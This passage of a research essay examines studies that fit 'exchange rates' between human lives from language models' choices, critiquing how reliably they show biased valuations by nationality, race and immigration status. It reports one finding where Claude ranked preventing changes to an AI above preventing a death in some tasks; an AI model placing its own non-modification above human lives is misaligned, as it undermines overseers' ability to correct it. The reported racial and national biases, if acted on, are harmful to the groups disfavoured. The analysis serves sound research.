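Nostalgebraist answered that the paper nevertheless describes its results as the value of lives. News about a life also carries information about the country. For example, news that an American was cured of malaria is partly bad, because malaria is rare in the United States and a case there might signal an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the same news about a Nigerian without valuing Nigerians more. Mazeika objected that the experiment's questions were about terminal illness, which occurs everywhere,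 and later argued that a version with the words "who would otherwise die" made it clear that only one group would be saved. Nostalgebraist asked whether the published figure had used those words, and Mazeika's next reply did not settle this.

The ten-to-one figure is hard to interpret as the value of a life. If the two wordings mean the same thing, rewording alone cut the rate by more than two thirds, and if they don't, the original wording measured how welcome a piece of news was.

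The two also disagreed about a single comparison, apparently because the service's answers varied between calls. Nostalgebraist had found that GPT-4o-mini preferred receiving $30 to saving one person's life with 68% probability when the life was listed first, but almost always chose the life when the order was reversed. Mazeika tried the same prompt and got the life more than 95% of the time. When nostalgebraist tried again, the answers sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10, and one pattern tended to last for several calls in a row. Mazeika pointed out that this did not affect the main result, because sums of money ranked near the bottom of the fitted ranking.

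### Reasoning before the answer

In the same discussion, Mazeika said that letting models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, but gave no figures there. Mazeika compared the two sets of results to fast and slow thinking in people, and agreed that a model has no single utility function. The value a model assigns to an outcome depends on how much computation it can use to answer the question.

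This concession matters most for the size of the exchange rates. The original prompt told models to reply with only a letter, whereas a model advising on who should receive medical care would probably reason first. But reasoning might also lead a model to identify the question as a test of fairness and give the approved answer, so a rate near 1 after reasoning is ambiguous in the same way as "No preference". *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses two versions of the same question, one that demands only a letter and one that invites models to reason first. Comparing the exchange rates from two such versions would show how much of the inequality remains when models reason first.

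### Reruns on newer models

In October 2025, a writer using the name Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models, with groups defined by race, sex, immigration status and religion. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, saving a white person was worth one eighth as much as saving a Black person and one eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's answers gave almost equal value to all racial groups except white people, who were valued at one twentieth as much as the others. Grok 4 Fast's answers gave about equal value to people of every race and sex.

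Grok's result is a useful control because it shows that the method does not produce large inequalities for every model. GPT-5's result is also informative because only one group stood apart, whereas a general inattention to numbers would have inflated the differences between all the groups.

Other results suggest that the models were partly reacting to labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable of the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable, though the two terms describe largely the same people. It also valued undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as highly as agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. With a slope of 0.25 and spreads of 1, a model would reach that rate if it chose the favoured group 94% of the time when the two groups were equal in number. That is a strong preference, but much easier to imagine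 than a willingness to let 7,000 ICE agents die to save one undocumented immigrant.

Two studies from 2026 repeated the method on newer models under more controlled conditions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. For lives saved in different countries, the utilities correctly predicted 93.4% of the choices not used to fit them. This is more evidence that the answers are not random. It doesn't show how much nationality matters, because the options also differed in the number of lives, and a model that always saved the larger group would be just as predictable.

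*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested the stability of the ranking more directly. Five models compared 50 outcomes, including preventing one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions. The choices were posed either as a bare question or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and the models could reason before answering.

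The rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96 across all 50 outcomes and 0.88 among the outcomes about human life. For the two tasks that differed most, the correlation was 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 0.42 for Qwen3. These figures may overstate how stable the regional order is, because a model that always ranked preventing a death above adding a year of life would have a higher correlation even if it didn't rank the regions consistently.

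Claude's ranking also shows that regional differences can persist when the model reasons. When writing the video script, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in two of the seven regions, but below preventing a death in the other five. It ranked the AI outcome above preventing a death in six regions in the school essay, and in none in the other three settings. So Claude did not value all the lives equally, but their value relative to other outcomes changed with the task.

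Trhlik and colleagues also measured exchange rates, but they divided one outcome's utility by another's instead of counting lives. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that spread is noise, since five noisy estimates of the same ratio would also differ. But noise alone would produce a factor of 2.47 only if each ratio were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, which seems unlikely for most pairs because each outcome took part in 980 choices per task.

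In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rank countries on traits such as having a more interesting culture. They compared the effect of changing the task with the effects of paraphrasing and changing the temperature. Changing the task produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests. Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, which is about the 5% expected by chance. The original checks across languages and labels could therefore have missed a larger source of variation. The researchers did not test whether the task changes the model's own preferences or only its guess about what the user wants to hear.

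### Would a model act on the rate?

Olli Järviniemi, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, argued that "willing to trade off" suggests how a model would act. Readers might expect GPT-4o to recommend sacrificing nearly ten Americans for one Japanese person in a war, to weight charities in the same proportion, or to accept more deaths among American workers if it ran a company. A choice between two letters is little evidence that the model would do any of these things.

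The team had also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities predict answers in another format, but these scenarios were still hypothetical, like the original choices. A member of the team also argued that stated values matter in themselves, since most of us would worry about a person who said they hated people from some country, even without proof that they would hurt anyone.

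Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of a particular nationality. The outcome was high in the model's own ranking in one version and low in the other. A panel of other models then compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

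| Comparison | Wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The second and third rows show that the panel could detect changes in quality and that the models reacted to some of the content of the prompts. The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any benefit from offering a preferred outcome is probably small. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models because of the cost.

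This result counts against the idea that the models work to bring about the outcomes they rank highly. It has less bearing on advice, because a model could translate equally well for any reward and still steer money towards one country. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' donation advice did follow their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Models can also act on their preferences in other areas. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Those preferences were about kinds of work, such as avoiding tedium, and not about whose life to save.

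Researchers could test whether GPT-4o acts on the ten-to-one rate in a realistic setting, such as a hospital budgeting task. If it does, it would fund a treatment that saves one Japanese patient over one that saves nine Americans. To check, researchers would swap the nationalities while keeping the costs, illnesses and numbers of patients fixed.
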